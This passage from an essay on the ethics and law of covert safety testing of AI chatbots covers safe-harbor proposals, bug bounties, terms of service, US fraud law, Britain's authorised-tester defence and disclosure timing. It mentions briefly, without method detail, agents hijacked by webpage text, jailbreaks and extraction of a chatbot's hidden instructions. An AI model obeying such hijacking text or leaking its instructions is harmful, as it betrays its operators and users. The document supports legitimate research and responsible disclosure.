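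Under the proposed safe harbor, the company could not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that power under their security policies at the time. If the company and the researcher disagreed, the researcher would have to justify her conduct in court afterwards. Longpre and colleagues argue that the safe harbor would not help criminals, because someone who had used the chatbot for fraud could not justify their conduct.

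The technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts, is harder to design because a researcher and a criminal may type the same words. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, so its staff could not interview every user before acting. Longpre and colleagues suggest two approaches. Universities and non-profits could vouch for researchers beforehand and give them traceable access keys, or companies could let researchers appeal a suspension, with reasons given and ideally an independent review.

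Letting researchers appeal account suspensions suits covert testing better than giving them access keys through a university. If a key identifies a researcher's messages, the company can answer them more carefully than it answers everyone else's. Such keys also usually give access to the API, not to an ordinary ChatGPT account. But an appeal may take weeks, and a suspension halfway through could ruin a test of whether a chatbot changes over time.

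A sealed list might solve both problems. The researcher would give a university a sealed list of her test accounts before starting. If the company closed one, the university would confirm that it belonged to a registered study, and the company would reopen it. The company would learn about that account and might look for similar ones, but it would not receive the whole list.

### What companies have offered since 2024

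Before the proposal was public, OpenAI saw a draft and extended its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, though the exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That finding rests on the original review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what changed during the year.

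The most developed safe harbor came from HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with people who look for flaws in their systems. In January 2026, it announced a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms and to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim. HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, adds that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

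This provides most of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues asked for. But HackerOne does not mention account bans, and exemptions from the terms may or may not prevent them. The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the energy supplier adopted it, the researcher would be safe from the supplier but not necessarily from the firm that provides the model.

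HackerOne names no adopters of the AI version in its announcement or guide. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to turn on the AI version separately. Participating companies display a badge on their HackerOne pages, so testers can check for it before they begin. Without a list of adopters, it is hard to say whether the framework has changed much.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, which pays people who report certain flaws. It covers three main areas:

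- AI agents that do something harmful, for example because text on a webpage has hijacked them. A hijack must work at least half the time.
- Leaks of OpenAI's confidential information.
- Ways to evade account restrictions and similar controls.

Jailbreaks are outside the programme, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A parental alert that never arrives might qualify. A drop in how often replies name a crisis hotline probably would not, because it has no single fix. The bounty is useful to people who study agents but offers little to the child-safety groups.

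### Agreeing to a test without knowing its date

A company can remove much of the conflict between consent and secrecy by promising in advance to allow testing. Suppose the energy supplier announces that for the next year anyone may hold up to fifty conversations with its chatbot under an invented name. Testers must not mention suicide, must leave when a person joins the chat, and must send the supplier their results before publishing. The supplier has then consented to the researcher's forty conversations without knowing that she exists. Her use of a false name deceives the company about as much as a fire drill deceives a manager who approved unannounced drills.

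If the supplier improves the chatbot because it expects tests, it would have to improve the answers for everyone, since it can't tell testers from customers. That is what the researcher wants. Warning staff could do more harm. After David Rosenhan told staff at a teaching hospital to expect impostors, they began to suspect real patients, and chat agents given a similar warning might doubt a customer in trouble. The promise should therefore cover only conversations with software, not those with human agents.

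Companies with dangerous products are also less likely to offer a safe harbor than companies with safe products. If testers needed one before they could test, they could examine careful companies thoroughly but negligent ones hardly at all. A published safe harbor is therefore a good reason to test within its rules, but a company should not become immune from covert testing by refusing to offer one.

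### Whether a clicked agreement binds a tester

Without a safe harbor, a tester may have to break the terms she accepted. The argument that people should keep their promises applies more strongly to her than to most customers, because few people read terms of service and she probably has. She also received a service in return for agreeing. And if a good cause were enough to release people from their agreements, the companies accused of copying Claude's answers could claim the same exemption by calling their work research.

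But a company should not use a contract to forbid scrutiny of something it sells to the public. A toaster maker that banned customers from measuring its toasters' temperature would be protecting itself at the expense of people who might get burned. Those people never agreed to the ban, and the buyer had no right to give up their safety for them. American law already reflects part of this argument. Xiao and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies whose terms stifled customers' reviews.

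The argument about scrutiny is convincing, but it justifies breaking only the rules that block scrutiny, such as a general ban on unsolicited safety testing. A tester should still respect limits on traffic and bans on using outputs to train a competing model, because she can usually do her work without breaking them. The duty to register accurately falls between these two groups. Accurate registration helps companies protect children and catch fraud. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old endangers no child, because she only receives the children's version herself. But someone who opens two hundred false accounts makes it harder to spot criminals who do the same, even if her reasons are good.

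Breaking a company's terms of service counts against a test but doesn't always make it wrong. A tester should break as few terms as she can, and she has little reason to complain if the company closes her false account after the test. She has more reason to complain if the company closes the account to stop her from publishing, because it would then be using its rules to suppress a finding.

### Sandvig v. Barr and the law on fraud

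The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer. American researchers once feared they could go to prison under it for breaking a website's terms. A group of academics who wanted to create false profiles on hiring websites to look for discrimination challenged the law in court. In 2018 a federal judge accepted that they had a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities". In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) the same judge dismissed the case because the Act did not cover what they planned to do.

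The Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone with legitimate access to a computer does not violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

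*Sandvig* is reassuring about false profiles, but its scope is narrow. One trial court interpreted one statute, and it did not decide whether a company may close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Contract claims are often worth little, because a test that doesn't damage the website causes almost no loss a court would compensate. In 2024 a California judge ruled against X, formerly Twitter, in its suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research on X's platform, and refused to let X recover damages for harm to its reputation. X appealed. Even a tester who wins such a case may spend years and a lot of money on it.

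Fraud is the risk that researchers tend to overlook, according to Xiao and colleagues. They discovered it while planning a study of online age checks, in which people would wear simple disguises and show various identity cards. Their lawyers were less worried about hacking law than about fraud. For a conviction under the federal wire-fraud law, a prosecutor must show four things:

1. The accused made a false statement that mattered.
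2. The accused intended to defraud.
3. The accused used interstate communications, which online activity nearly always does.
4. The scheme would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded.

The energy researcher's invented job loss would probably not satisfy the second and fourth parts, because she wants to learn what the chatbot tells any customer in debt. A tester who tricks a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions faces more legal risk, since the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property. Courts have sometimes protected undercover reporters, reasoning that a plan to expose bad practices is not a plan to defraud, but their rulings are inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the normal price for any paid service and avoid obtaining anything else of value.

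False identity documents are riskier still, because separate laws restrict making and using them. At present, testers from child-safety groups can usually pose as teenagers by typing a birth date. If companies check identity cards instead, children may be safer, but testing the new system could require a forged card. Testers would then have a much stronger reason to get permission first or to ask a regulator to run the test.

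Prosecutors can also misuse fraud law. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a state that wants to impose age checks might threaten researchers who show that the checks don't work. A company's safe harbor would help these researchers by showing that the company had accepted their methods, but the company cannot promise that the state will not prosecute.

### Britain's authorised testers

Some tests are illegal even with the company's permission. To find out whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, a tester has to request one, and if the safeguards fail, she has created the image. In Britain, developers could be criminally liable for this even when testing their own model for safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images and gets them removed, reported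 that depictions of children under three rose from five in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed a defence for "authorised testers" as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would let technology firms and child-safety charities check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the Home Office minister Lord Hanson introduced the detailed amendments in the House of Lords on 27 November.

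The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave 29 June as the date on which it would take effect. But different parts of a British act often start on different dates, and the testing defence protects only people the government has authorised. It is unclear whether the defence is in force yet, or whether the government has authorised anyone. Until both are certain, nobody should rely on the defence to run such a test.

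Permission is essential here because the test itself can produce the material that the law exists to prevent, whatever the tester's intentions. Some of the contractors on Meta's Project Cannes feared this when they typed sexual prompts in a child's voice. A scheme like Britain's could give such contractors a clear answer before they start, provided that the authorisation covers them as well as their employer.

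### What a tester owes the company afterwards

A company that had no chance to object to a test beforehand has a good claim to hear the results before the public does. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagree widely about whether and when to notify companies. Some researchers share dangerous findings only with a few close contacts, which leaves both the company and the public uninformed.

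How long testers should wait before publishing a finding depends mainly on whether publication would help users or people who want to harm them. Publishing a jailbreak gives criminals something to copy, while reporting that a parental alert is broken gives them very little and lets parents stop relying on it immediately. The table lists suggested waiting periods for four kinds of finding, based on the 90 days that Google's Project Zero normally allows and the ten working days that European authorities give companies to respond.

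| Finding | What the company should receive | When to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wording that produces dangerous instructions | The exact prompts and replies, privately | After a fix or 90 days, without the working prompts |
| A safety feature that fails in ordinary use | Transcripts, times and account settings | After ten working days, or at once if users are in danger |
| A policy of refusing people a service | Transcripts and dates | After ten working days, unless a planned lawsuit justifies a delay |
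| A leak of other customers' data | Enough to locate the leak, with no further copies | After the company has closed the leak or had a fair chance to |

The tester can keep her account names secret until the last conversation, but once she accuses the company of something, it needs those names to find the conversations in its logs. She should not name any staff who answered her.

A developer's right of reply does not let it block publication. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, supports researchers' right to publish flaws and asks only that they give notice first and coordinate the timing. That is reasonable as long as the coordination has a deadline. Some bug bounties are stricter, and Xiao and colleagues warn of non-disclosure duties and long embargoes. Testers should read those conditions before submitting anything, because they may be giving up their ability to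 warn the public in exchange for a reward.

If the company replies that it has fixed the fault, she should repeat part of the test before she publishes, much as California retested some of the recalled Volkswagens.
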